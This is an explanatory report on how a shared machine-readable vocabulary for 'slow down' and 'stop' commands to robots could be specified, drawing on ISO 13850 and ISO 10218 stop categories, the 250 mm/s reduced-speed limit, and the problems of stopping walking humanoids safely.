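# Standardised safety command languages for robots: how a shared vocabulary for "slow down" and "stop" could be specified

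## What a shared safety language for robots would do

A safety command language for robots is a fixed set of machine-readable messages, with agreed meanings, that slow or stop a robot. Every maker's robots would respond to the same few messages, so people and systems with no connection to a robot's owner could send them. Warehouses, mines, farms and railways already use parts of such a language, each for its own machines. Nobody has yet combined these parts into one vocabulary for robots in general.

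A delivery robot carrying linen might come round the corner into a hospital corridor where disinfectant has just spilled. An outside contractor runs the robot, and nobody on the ward knows who made it. A nurse kneeling by the spill wants the robot to stop, while a cleaner further along only needs it to slow down. The hospital's building system lists the corridor as closed, and a floor-scrubbing robot of another make is on its way and needs the space. The nurse, the cleaner, the building system and the scrubbing robot are all third parties, meaning any person, device or authority that is neither the delivery robot's maker nor its operator.

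None of them can do much. The nurse could press the robot's stop button, if she can find it and reach it without walking through the spill, or phone the contractor, if there is a number on the robot's side. The building system and the scrubber can't send the delivery robot a warning, because it accepts commands only from the contractor's software. The robot's own sensors might detect the spill in time, or they might miss a thin film of liquid.

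Something similar has already happened outdoors. Richard Gorman, a battalion chief in Jersey City, New Jersey, describes it first-hand in 1st Responder News' *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity*. His crew was taking down a 35-foot ladder, and the officers were looking up to keep its tip clear of electrical lines, when a firefighter pointed out a delivery robot on the ground. It had driven into the scene and was making repeated three-point turns to find a way out. The fire department was in charge of the scene but had no control over the robot, so the crew stopped all movement, carried the ladder back to the truck and pulled a hose off the pavement to let the robot leave.

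### Buttons, safeguards, remote controls and commands

People use "kill switch" loosely for several different things, and most of them would not have helped in Jersey City.

A stop button on a robot works for anyone, but only within arm's reach. On the mobile robots that MiR's *Emergency stop* covers, the buttons sit in an electrical circuit, and the customer can add as many as the job needs. The robot can operate while the circuit is closed and stops when it breaks. This design is robust because a cut wire has the same effect as a pressed button. Software may not offer an alternative, even to the robot's owner. In *Is it true that there is no emergency stop*, a thread on ABB's user forum, a developer asked whether the company's programming kit included an emergency stop and was told that only hardware can trigger one. A forum answer is thin evidence about one product, though it fits the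 way the MiR circuit works.

A safeguard acts without a human decision. A laser scanner, for instance, halts the robot when somebody comes too close. But a safeguard responds only to what its sensors detect. The caution tape in Jersey City hung at chest height, and the robot's logistics manager told the department that the machine would have recognised a traffic cone, which stands within its field of view.

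An operator's remote control works from much further away, but only on that operator's robots. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots on city pavements, offers fire and police departments round-the-clock operations centres that can pause, reroute or disable its machines, according to *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)*. This helps an officer who knows which company runs the robot and has time to call. Gorman found remote override slow because the remote operator first tries to work out how the robot got into trouble.

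A common command would work from a distance, like a remote control, and be open to anyone, like an emergency stop button. A third party could send it without knowing who made the robot or who runs it. Most of the difficulties come from combining remote access with open access.

### The basic safety terms

A safety function is a machine function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Braking when a scanner triggers it is a safety function, but picking the shortest route to the pharmacy is not. Engineers build each safety function to a rated reliability, called its safety integrity, which they express as a performance level (PL) or a safety integrity level (SIL).

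The rating distinguishes a safety function from behaviour that only looks like one. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes robot models that stop when they detect people entering their working area, but adds that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A visitor watching the robot stop could not tell whether the function was safety-rated, yet only a rating would give grounds for expecting the robot to stop reliably.

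A robot's safe state is the condition, declared for that robot, in which it no longer endangers people. For a wheeled cart, this is usually a standstill with the brakes on. For a walking robot, it cannot be a simple loss of power, because the robot would fall over. The humanoid in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore comes to a controlled halt on its feet and keeps balancing.

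An emergency stop is a stop that a person starts to avert harm. It overrides other functions and holds until it is reset. The *Safety manual for robot* for one family of industrial arms sets out the usual conditions. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which supplements the machine's safeguards and cannot replace them. Only a deliberate action at the device that gave the command can reset it, and resetting it allows a restart but does not cause one. Someone must first inspect the machine and find out why the button was pressed.

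A safeguard starts a protective stop, which lets motion end in an orderly way. Universal Robots' *Connecting an Emergency Stop Device vs. a Safeguard Protective Device* (2020) treats protective stops and emergency stops as separate safety functions, with separate instructions for wiring each to the company's arms.

These definitions are hard to apply to the hospital corridor. The nurse's "stop" would be an emergency stop, since a person starts it, while the same word from the building system would be closer to a protective stop. If the nurse sends hers from a handset and then takes the handset with her when she goes off shift, the robot stays stopped in the corridor, because the stop has to be reset at the original device. A shared language therefore needs a release command, which lets the robot move normally again, and a rule about who may send it.

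### The working parts of a language

To design such a language, its authors would have to settle six things:

- The meaning of each command, in physical terms. Makers already differ here. The experimenters in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) fitted touch-sensitive skins to robot arms and found that the arms' stop types did not exactly match those in the standard. An outside device could trigger only some of them.
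- The message: which robots it addresses, how long it lasts, and what the robot sends back.
- The network that carries it. A broken wire stops a MiR robot, whereas a lost radio message leaves a robot driving on unless its designers have provided for silence.
- Authority, meaning who may send which command to which robot.
- The robot's response, including what it does when it cannot comply safely.
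- A test that an independent laboratory can repeat, to check that a robot responds to a command as the specification requires.

People are likely to argue most about who has the authority to stop a robot, because a stop command that anybody can send can also be used for pranks, theft and sabotage. When the European Parliament was discussing kill switches in January 2017, a reader commenting on Slashdot's *Europe calls for mandatory kill switches on robots* doubted that makers of autonomous drones would let "any joker with an antenna" shut one down. There can also be good reasons for a robot not to stop. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) describes a robot carrying emergency supplies to a cardiac patient, which may not be able to wait. If a nurse stopped that robot because of a wet floor, the delay could do more harm than the floor would.

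Stopping is sometimes the wrong request. Futurism describes two delivery robots that came face to face in Hollywood, beside police, firefighters and paramedics treating a man. The robots stopped and stayed in the way. In Jersey City, too, a stop command would have ended the machine's manoeuvring but left it among the hoses, when the crew wanted it to leave. "Slow down" and "stop" are the smallest useful vocabulary, but some third parties will soon also want a command that tells a robot to leave.

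### More robots, more makers, less training

Robots used to work mostly among people familiar with them. *ISO/NP 25874*, a notice of a proposed international standard from the British standards body BSI, distinguishes industrial robots, which work where the public has restricted access or none, from service robots, which people of any age or ability may use. The proposed standard would set safety requirements common to both.

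The second group is growing quickly. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) that makers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics. Industrial robots are still far more numerous, with about 5 million in operation, but most bystanders never meet one.

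Humanoids are the newest addition. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026) reports that an official of China's industry ministry said in October that the country had produced more than 40,000 of them by the end of June and expected the year's total to pass 100,000. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) summarises an industry report that puts China's share of world shipments at 97%, which would leave a little over a thousand for the rest of the world. These figures come from bodies with a stake in the industry's growth, and they don't show how many of the robots work near the public rather than in factories, laboratories or showrooms.

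The need for a common command depends as much on how many kinds of robot there are as on how many robots there are. The same official counted more than 400 humanoid models in China alone. Jersey City's fire department is preparing an orientation course with Avride, one delivery company, but Gorman notes that other robots run on other systems. A crew can learn a few companies' procedures, but not hundreds.

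Mistakes also have worse consequences when the robot is larger. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the average humanoid as 163 cm tall and 66 kg. If it fails badly, it may fall on whatever is beside it, and the report mentions pets, toddlers and the elderly. Its contributors want an accepted safety standard before these machines work around untrained people. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) tested service robots in places such as a public library and a park, and found few, if any, standards that applied to robots in public spaces. The researchers had to devise their own test objects, including a standing and a squatting five-year-old child, a hiking pole and the shiny leg of a charcoal grill. Everyone involved agreed on testing each robot's emergency stop button,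 because it was the only means of outside intervention they could take for granted.

### Proposals for a universal command

No standards body appears to have adopted a stop or slow command that every robot must obey, and nobody seems to have published one in enough detail for a manufacturer to implement. Several people have arrived at similar ideas from different starting points.

*The Robot Protocol*, a blog essay by the economist Robin Hanson, comes closest to covering all that a shared safety language would do. Hanson expects people to want a minimal set of social capacities from any robot in public, and lists things that people now say to one another, including "Stop, this is the police!", "Get out of my way" and an order to leave the area. He mainly argues that a standard covering all robots for decades cannot fit each machine's circumstances, so it should require only capacities that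 people especially value and that are cheap to build almost anywhere. This is a good argument for a very short vocabulary. Hanson also considers tethering each robot to a person on call, but doubts that this would be enough. He does not explain how a robot would know that a voice belongs to the police, and he accepts that the protocol may end up as a social convention without the force of law.

Mady Delvaux drafted the European Parliament's 2017 proposal on the legal treatment of robots. It recommended that robots have kill switches, Inverse reported, and raised the possibility of a legal status of "electronic persons". But requiring a switch does not give a stranger a way to operate it. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who studied a "big red button" for learning systems, wanted the interrupt signal to be proprietary so that only the system's owners could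 send it, according to Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I*. That was sensible for their problem, but it would prevent a nurse who doesn't own the robot from stopping it.

Other projects supply rules or information rather than immediate commands. Bern Grush leads the work on ISO 4448, a draft standard for pavement robots and kerbside vehicles. In Viodi's *Get Ready for Sidewalk Robots* (2021), he said it lets a city express its rules in a form that robot providers can understand. An industry group led by Andrew Singletary of 3Laws and Daniel Theobald, who created an earlier data-sharing standard for mobile robots, wants robots to broadcast their location, speed, direction, health, availability and what they are trying to do. For example, one robot can signal that it is staying put so that another can choose a different route. TechNewsWorld's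 *Robotics Framework Aims to Prevent Conflicts in Shared Spaces* describes the scheme as voluntary and mentions no stop command.

Global Times (2026) reports that China's industry ministry is seeking comments on a mandatory ethics standard that would give each humanoid robot a unique, tamper-proof identifier. Someone giving a command in a crowded corridor needs a way to single out one robot, and the identifier could provide it. The standard's reported contents include a one-touch control for switching off a robot's emotional mode, but no command for stopping its movement.

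*Concept and Prototype of an "Asimov Box" for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, Princeton, 2026) proposes an independent checker between a robot's language model and its motors. The checker receives the planned movements over a one-way link, without the user's request, and can amend them if they break its rules. A device in that position would be well placed to enforce a stop command from outside, but the design has no channel for receiving one.

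*Design and Development of a Wireless Emergency Start and Stop System* (García, Barber and Salichs, 2014) describes the closest piece of engineering, an older and more modest system that linked robots by radio to many users' remote controls. The emergency system ran alongside each robot's main control but independently of it, so a fault in one need not disable the other. Before relying on the system, the robot had to confirm that it was switched on, determine how many remotes belonged to it, and detect whether any had lost contact. That covers much of what the nurse would need, provided that someone had paired her remote with the robot beforehand.

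## How industrial standards define stopping and slowing

A shared command language could take most of its meanings from three industrial standards, which already define several kinds of stop. IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the electrical equipment of machines and sorts stops into three categories. ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers emergency stops on almost any machine. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with one part for the robot itself and another for the complete installation around it.

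When a standard for one type of machine differs from a general standard, the machine-specific one takes precedence. A robot maker therefore follows ISO 10218 where it differs from ISO 13850. A shared language would probably also need a few general rules, with some room for exceptions for each type of robot.

### Three ways to stop a robot arm

Suppose an arm is lifting a metal casting off a conveyor, and its gripper is moving at one metre per second when a stop signal arrives.

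In a category 0 stop, the control system cuts power to the motors at once. The motors can no longer slow the arm, so the brakes in its joints have to stop it. On a typical arm, electric current holds these brakes open, and springs clamp them shut when the current stops. Each joint stops independently, so the gripper may swerve off its planned path, and the jolt strains the gears and the grip on the casting. The advantage of a category 0 stop is that it depends on very few parts working.

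In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm under control, and the system cuts the power only once the arm is still. The brakes then hold it in place. Stopping this way is gentler on the machine and the casting, but the motors and their controller must keep working correctly until the arm stops.

A category 2 stop slows the robot under control, as a category 1 stop does, but leaves the power on afterwards. The motors hold the arm up, and it can resume work quickly. However, a fault in the controller could set it moving again, so something has to keep checking that it stays still.

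ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015) allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, and the designer chooses between them after assessing the risks. The stop must end hazardous movement without creating new hazards, so some auxiliary equipment may have to keep running, such as brakes or a magnetic chuck that holds the workpiece. If the arm in the example carried its casting with an electromagnet, cutting every circuit would drop the casting on anyone below.

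Losing power can itself be a hazard. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 clause by clause. It reports that the new edition requires manufacturers to keep the arm in a safe position if the power fails, and to deal with the risks from gravity and stored energy. Brakes can hold an arm that is bolted to the floor, but they would not keep a walking robot upright.

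A nurse who wants a delivery robot to stop can't sensibly choose among these categories, because she doesn't know how its brakes work or what it is carrying. The robot's designer does, so a shared "stop" command should specify the result, such as a standstill within a declared time, and leave the choice of category to the designer.

### What an emergency stop is for

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to override other functions and stay in effect until someone deliberately resets it. The reset must not itself start the machine. The stop must be available at all times and in every operating mode. However, it must not interfere with other protective functions, such as freeing a trapped person or putting out a fire.

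A less familiar rule requires the designer to make sure that an operator can decide to press the button without first working out what else will happen. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) does not discuss this rule but gives a good reason for it. The paper treats the decision as telling a signal from noise. The operator sees the arm move, isn't sure whether the movement is dangerous, and weighs the harm of ignoring a real danger against the trouble of a false alarm. If restarting the robot is a nuisance, or her managers press her to keep the line moving, she waits for stronger evidence and misses more of the real dangers. This part of the paper is a model that the researchers did not test, but it still seems a fair description of what a nurse might do if she thought her command would strand every robot in the building.

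The number of robots an emergency stop device halts depends on its span of control, which is the section of machinery it acts on. The span normally covers the whole machine. ISO 13850 allows a smaller span where stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, and a larger one where a group of machines belongs together. Spans may overlap. The designer sets them by considering how much of the machinery a person can see from the device, whether that person could recognise a dangerous situation from there, and what hazards are nearby. Where there are several spans, each device has to show which one it controls, preferably with a pictogram or by its position.

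People assume that a stop button on a production line stops the machine it sits on. A handset carried in a nurse's pocket has no fixed position to show which robots it controls. If she presses stop in a corridor with two robots, she needs to know beforehand whether this will stop one of them, both, or also a third robot on the floor above. A shared language would therefore have to include the command's span in the message and require the handset to display it.

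Wireless devices also make it harder to meet the rule that the stop is always available, because someone in danger may reach for a red button that has lost its connection. *News About Changes in Robot Standards* (Fryman, 2007) says that an emergency stop device is not an emergency stop "when it isn't connected". Jeff Fryman directed standards development at the Robotic Industries Association, a US trade body, when the first rules for cableless robot pendants arrived. ISO 13850 has separate provisions for portable control stations and for resetting the cableless ones.

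Under ISO 13850, even a permanently connected button can't take the place of a safeguard, and Helander and colleagues' model shows why. They divide a person's total response time *T* into the time to perceive the movement, the time to decide and the time to move the hand:

*T* = *T*(perceive) + *T*(decide) + *T*(move)

A robot at distance *d*, approaching at speed *v*, reaches a person in time *d*/*v*. If *T* is longer than that, the person presses the button too late. An arm half a metre away and moving at one metre per second leaves half a second for all three steps, assuming it stops instantly when the person presses the button.

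The required reliability follows the same reasoning. In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the default for an emergency stop is performance level (PL) c, on a scale that runs from a to e, the most reliable. For a protective stop it is PL d, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The protective stop has the higher default because it has to work every time somebody walks into the robot's area, perhaps dozens of times a day, while the emergency stop is needed only on the rare occasion when the other measures have not been enough. A third party's stop command would belong in the same backup role as the emergency stop. If makers took it as a reason to fit cheaper scanners, people near the robots could become less safe.

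### Stops for ordinary use

Most stops in a factory are not emergencies, and ISO 10218 has separate functions for them.

Protective stops are the most common kind of stop. Safeguards trigger them, and in some circumstances a person can too. For example, a person working beside a moving arm may have to hold an enabling switch, and the arm makes a protective stop when she lets go. She can therefore stop the arm without noticing a danger or finding a button.

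The 2025 edition adds a requirement for a normal stop. IBF Solutions explain that this is for occasions such as the end of a shift, when the robot should halt without letting go of its load. It is also meant to keep people from using the emergency stop for routine purposes. The hospital would have the same problem if its robots understood only one kind of stop. A cleaner who wants a robot to wait while she moves her bucket would send the same command as someone with a foot under a wheel, and somebody would have to inspect and reset the robot each time.

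The 2025 edition provides a safety function called monitored standstill for a robot that stands still with its motors powered. The 2011 edition called this a "safety-rated monitored stop". The function detects movement in an arm that should be still, which is the check a category 2 stop needs. It would suit the cleaner because the robot could start moving again promptly once she had moved the bucket.

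The new edition also adds functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. For robots without these functions, Hartmann and colleagues report, the maker must measure both at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. These measurements now include category 2 stops. The instruction handbook must also describe each safety function in detail, with its reliability and response time. Makers of industrial robots therefore already have to produce most of the figures that an outsider would need to judge whether a stop command can work in time. At present, makers put these figures in a handbook for the company that installs the robot, where a passing machine or a building system can't read them.

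### Reduced speed and the 250 mm/s limit

For the same braking, a robot's stopping distance falls with the square of its speed, so a robot that has already slowed down will travel very little after a later "stop" command. If the arm in the earlier example brakes at a steady two metres per second squared, it needs half a second and 25 cm to stop from one metre per second. At a quarter of that speed, it stops in an eighth of a second and under 2 cm.

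ISO 10218 limits reduced speed to 250 mm/s, about a quarter of a slow walking pace, and whoever designs the installation can set a lower value for the job. The limit mainly protects people who must stand close to a robot arm while they program it by hand. ANSI, the US standards institute, lists three operating modes in the 2025 edition: automatic, manual reduced speed and manual high speed. IBF Solutions describes reduced speed as a mandatory safety function with a default of performance level d (PL d).

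A limit of this kind depends on the system that enforces it, and the new edition makes this clearer. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, two product specialists at the control-systems maker KEBA welcome a requirement that the robot's safety system monitor its speed in manual reduced-speed mode. The requirement applies to Class II robots, which include nearly all industrial arms. Class I covers only very weak robots, with moving parts of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 mm/s. Hartmann and colleagues give the basic requirement as PL d for Class II and PL b for Class I.

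According to KEBA's specialists, a maker can show in two ways that a Class II safety function is reliable enough. The traditional way is to meet PL d with a duplicated structure, so that one fault doesn't disable the function. The new edition also accepts a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or roughly one failure in 260 years of continuous running. A delivery robot that slows on request through its ordinary navigation software would have no comparable evidence of reliability.

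Helander and colleagues trace the 250 mm/s figure to the US robot standard of 1986, which required every robot to have a "slow speed" and limited any part of the robot to 25 cm (10 inches) per second. ISO endorsed the same limit, which the researchers call "clearly arbitrary". At the time, Underwriters Laboratories, the US testing organisation, suggested only six inches per second, and a Japanese industrial safety association recommended 14 cm per second.

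Of these, only the Japanese value seemed to come from an experiment with people. Sugimoto and colleagues asked volunteers to press a button that should have made a robot rise. Instead it moved towards them, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They took 0.53 seconds on average to hit the stop. To allow for slower people, the researchers added two standard deviations, which gave 1.42 seconds. An arm moving at 14 cm per second covers just under 20 cm in that time. A worker programming a robot may hold his face 20 to 30 cm from it to see well, so he would just have time to stop it. At 25 cm per second, the arm would travel about 35 cm, more than the distance to his face.

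Helander and colleagues then ran their own pilot experiment, with more reassuring results. Nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth and pressed a button when it overshot its target. At 15 cm per second, they took about 400 milliseconds to react, and the arm travelled 6 cm too far. At 25 cm per second, they reacted in about 310 milliseconds because the faster movement was easier to notice, and the overshoot grew by only about 1.5 cm. At 45 cm per second, the overshoot reached 10.9 cm. But the men had practised, knew what to look for and had nothing else to do. The researchers found the safety implications hard to interpret and called for more work.

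Neither experiment applies well to a hospital corridor, because both involved someone who was watching the robot and had a stop button within reach. A patient on crutches may be looking the other way and has no button. The main merit of 250 mm/s for a shared language is that robot makers already build to it, but that is no reason to believe it is a safe speed for every robot near every person.

It is also unclear which part of a robot the 250 mm/s limit should apply to. The 1986 limit applied to any part. Control Design, a trade magazine, links today's figure to the tool centre point, which the installer defines relative to the end of the arm. A delivery cart has no such point. If an arm rides on a moving base, the gripper's speed over the floor also depends on the speed of the base. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* gives a robot maker's view of this problem. Makers may now have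 to explain to installers how the limit applies when the whole base moves, which the article describes as possible but "a head scratcher". A shared "slow down" would have to define speed at the point that matters to a bystander, probably the part of the machine moving fastest relative to the floor.

The hospital cart also falls outside ISO 10218. ISO's *Robotics*, the first part of the 2025 edition, excludes service robots that the public can get near, healthcare robots, and the movement of any platform that carries an arm. ISO 13850 excludes only hand-held or hand-operated machines and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The emergency stop rules therefore already cover the cart, but its "slow" would need to be defined elsewhere.

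### How the names drift

The limit has had the same value since 1986, but its name has changed, and two trade accounts disagree about which way. Fryman reported in 2007 that "slow speed" had become "reduced speed". Brough, a safety specialist at the sensor maker SICK, reported in a 2013 column, *Harmonized safety standards bring continuity and clarity to robot use*, that "reduced speed" had become "slow speed". Both reported that "safety stop" had become "protective stop".

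They were writing about different documents. In 2007 the United States adopted the first international standard for building robots, ISO 10218-1:2006, but kept its own R15.06 standard of 1999 in force beside it. Brough was describing the 2012 edition of R15.06, which brought the US rules into line with ISO's 2011 edition. The successive texts use these terms:

| Standard | Name for the speed limit | Name for a safeguard's stop |
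|---|---|---|
| US R15.06-1999 | slow speed | safety stop |
| ISO 10218-1:2006 | reduced speed | protective stop |
| ISO 10218-1:2011 | clause headed "Speed control" | protective stop |
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | reduced speed | protective stop |

The contents list of ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006) includes a clause called "Reduced speed control", which confirms Fryman's account. The 2011 edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, shortens the heading to "Speed control", so the heading alone can't rule out Brough's version. But the other changes in Brough's list go from the old American term to the international one, and the 2025 edition still uses "reduced speed". He most likely reversed this pair, a mistake that a trade magazine reader in 2013 could not easily have spotted.

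More careful authors have made similar mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues say that the 2025 edition renamed "safeguarded space", the area that a robot's safeguards protect, to "protected space". But ISO's English text of that edition still uses "safeguarded space", under the same clause number that they cite for "protected space". The number of defined terms in ISO 10218-1 rose from 38 to 81 between the two editions, which leaves plenty of room for such errors.

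People can usually tell from context that "slow speed" and "reduced speed" mean the same thing, but software can't be expected to. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, already has a formal data type for a robot's protective stop function. A stop can therefore have one machine-readable definition across makers, although a data type only describes the function and doesn't authorise anyone to trigger it.

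The OPC definition refers to clause 5.5.3 of the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1. In the 2025 edition, protective stops are in clause 5.4.3, and 5.5.3 covers the monitoring of speed limits. The old edition will remain in circulation for a while. Slovakia, for example, will withdraw its national version on 31 March 2027, according to ÚNMS SR's *Robotics* (2025), the Slovak edition of the new standard. A3, the successor to Fryman's association, states that its new US standard, R15.06, includes both parts of the 2025 text in full.

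A shared language would need a permanent code for each command, with the physical definition attached and a version number in the message. Names and clause numbers change too much to identify commands reliably. For example, clause 5.5.2 of ISO 10218-1 covered the emergency stop in the 2011 edition, but covers resetting and restarting the robot in the 2025 edition.

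## Robots that become dangerous when they stop

Most machine safety standards assume that a machine is harmless once it has stopped and lost power. This is true of a cart or a bolted-down arm, but not of a robot that has to keep its balance. A shared "stop" command would have to work for all three.

### Why a walking robot falls

An object at rest stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above the area that its feet or wheels enclose. A four-wheeled cart on a level floor always meets this condition, but a robot in mid-stride usually doesn't. It stands on one foot while its weight moves past that foot, and it avoids falling by putting the other foot down in the right place in time. If the power fails, it can't complete the step and falls. Locking the joints with brakes wouldn't prevent this, because the robot would topple as a rigid body.

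Prather and Keller call stability the "critical bottleneck" in humanoid standards. By a rough calculation, if a humanoid of average height, 163 cm, toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about seven metres per second, and it could land on anyone within 1.6 metres of its feet. A real robot's knees and hips would probably fold, slowing the fall and reducing its reach.

A humanoid also needs power to stand still, unlike a parked cart, which stays safe with a flat battery. Even after a successful stop, the humanoid can fall if its balance software crashes.

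### An attempt to certify a humanoid's stop

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, published in August 2026, four Siemens engineers examined how much of a humanoid's stop they could assess with existing standards. They put a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. It walked between two stations along a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the area, and a light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams, guarded the open side. If a person broke the beams or pressed an emergency stop button, a safety controller sent the robot a stop message by radio. A program on the robot's computer then signalled the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced halt. The robot could not move again until somebody reset the system by hand.

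The engineers compared this arrangement with a published Siemens example of an emergency stop for an ordinary machine. The Siemens stop has a calculated probability of dangerous failure of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or roughly one failure in 15,000 years of continuous running, which meets the highest performance level, PL e. Its last stage is two heavy-duty switches that cut the power, and engineers know how often such switches fail. The humanoid uses its balance software instead of these switches. Nobody has established how often that software fails, and the robot's computer is not safety-rated, so the engineers claim no rating for the complete stop. They have also not yet calculated one for their own sensors and controller, although there are established methods for this.

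The part that they could not certify also takes up most of the time:

| Stage of the stop | Time | Do existing standards cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | yes |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 ms | yes |
| Radio carries the message | 30–39 ms, with a timeout at 192 ms | yes |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | no |
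| Robot reaches a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | no |

The engineers put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. The longest times in the table add up to that only if the radio message arrives normally, and to nearly 1.3 seconds if it takes the full 192 milliseconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so somebody could come about two metres closer before the robot stopped. That is more than the shorter side of the work area, and the robot may be walking towards the person at the same time.

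A humanoid's stopping time varies so much partly because it depends on when in its stride the message arrives. With both feet on the floor, the robot can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it has to finish the step first. Braking too hard can tip it too far to recover its balance, so a more urgent stop is not always safer. Any stopping time the maker declares would have to be the time for the worst moment in the stride.

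The engineers tested how the robot responded to losing contact by cutting the connection in four ways, such as switching off the radio access point or disconnecting an antenna, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but twelve trials without a fall cannot rule out a failure rate as high as one in five. The engineers have left the robot's stopping distance and the system's overall reliability to a later study.

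It is also unclear whether this halt would count as an emergency stop. The engineers tentatively compare it to a category 1 stop, which ends with the power off. But the G1 keeps its motors on to stand, as in a category 2 stop, which ISO 13850 does not allow for emergency stops. To satisfy that rule, a humanoid might have to kneel or sit before its power went off, which would take longer than stopping on its feet.

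### The standard in preparation

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for such robots. BSI's notice of the original proposal explains why existing standards were not enough. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industrial sites.

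The new standard covers all robots that could fall over if the power failed. ISO's summary of the draft therefore includes two-legged and four-legged robots as well as wheeled ones that balance. The standard does not try to define a humanoid. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, told ZDNet Korea that the industry finds it hard to agree on a definition because the number of arms, legs and wheels varies so much.

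It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also excludes robots that people ride, wear or continuously steer. It would not cover a humanoid on a hospital ward, even if the same model were certified for a car factory.

Franklin says more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* lists the leaders of the US delegation as Franklin, Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, and Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics, who is the project leader. Both companies make walking robots, so they know the problem well and have a commercial interest in how it is solved.

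ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028, which Franklin calls fast for this kind of work. By June 2026 a draft had reached the committee for comment, but a wider round of comments and voting still has to follow. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. Even if all goes to plan, makers will have sold many humanoids before the standard appears.

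The drafters want the standard to define safety outcomes and let each manufacturer choose the technical means, because control software changes quickly and a rule written around today's methods could soon be out of date. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), Novanta, a supplier of robot components that belongs to the working group, expects the standard to take this approach.

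However, an outcome is harder to check than a component. An inspector can see whether a machine has two power switches, but has to test a robot many times to learn whether it stays on its feet. Prather and Keller suggest that the standards body ASTM develop the test methods, IEEE the performance measures and ISO the safety limits.

### Finishing the task before stopping

A robot may also need time before it stops because of what it is doing. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, give the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Freezing halfway or letting go could injure the patient. They therefore separate withdrawing a robot's permission to work from physically stopping it, and propose six graduated responses. The table adds an assessment of whether a third party could command each one.

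| Response proposed in ARC-2 | Could a third party command it? |
|---|---|
| Switch to a restricted fallback mode | Only in general terms, because the restrictions differ from robot to robot |
| Reduce speed and autonomy | Speed, yes, and an outsider can measure the result; autonomy is much harder to specify or check |
| Carry on to a safe intermediate state, such as a supported patient | A third party could set a deadline, but the robot's designer has to define the state |
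| Hand over to a qualified operator | A third party could make the robot call for one, but not ensure that anyone comes |
| Make a controlled stop if nobody takes over in time | Yes, if the robot's design determines how it stops |
| Make an emergency stop, cutting the power at once if necessary | Yes, but a third party should not be able to order the power cut |

The third response would be the most useful addition to a simple "stop". A nurse who sees a robot lifting a patient wants it to put the patient down safely before it stops. She can't describe the safe position in a message and shouldn't have to.

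Handover would work less well in the hospital corridor. A nurse may be qualified to support a patient but not know how to operate the robot, while the contractor who does know can only be reached by phone. Eide and Holt require each robot's authorisation to specify the operator's qualifications, the longest acceptable wait and what happens if nobody suitable is available. In public places, a suitable operator may usually be unavailable.

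The emergency stop is a more serious problem. Eide and Holt allow an immediate power cut after a collision, after the robot exceeds a force limit, or when it suddenly leaves its permitted work area. For a humanoid, cutting the power would make it fall just when a person is likely to be close. The robot's designer would have to replace the power cut with the fastest stop that keeps the robot upright.

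ARC-2 is an untested proposal. Eide and Holt give no time limits for the steps, because these depend on the task, and they leave open whether withdrawing a robot's permission is itself a safety function that needs a reliability rating. They also have no data from working robots on how often the sequence would start at the wrong time.

### A second movement after the first stop

A crash in San Francisco shows what can happen when a machine keeps moving to reach a place its designers consider safer. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Cruise (2024) later filed a technical analysis of the crash, commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent, with California's utilities regulator.

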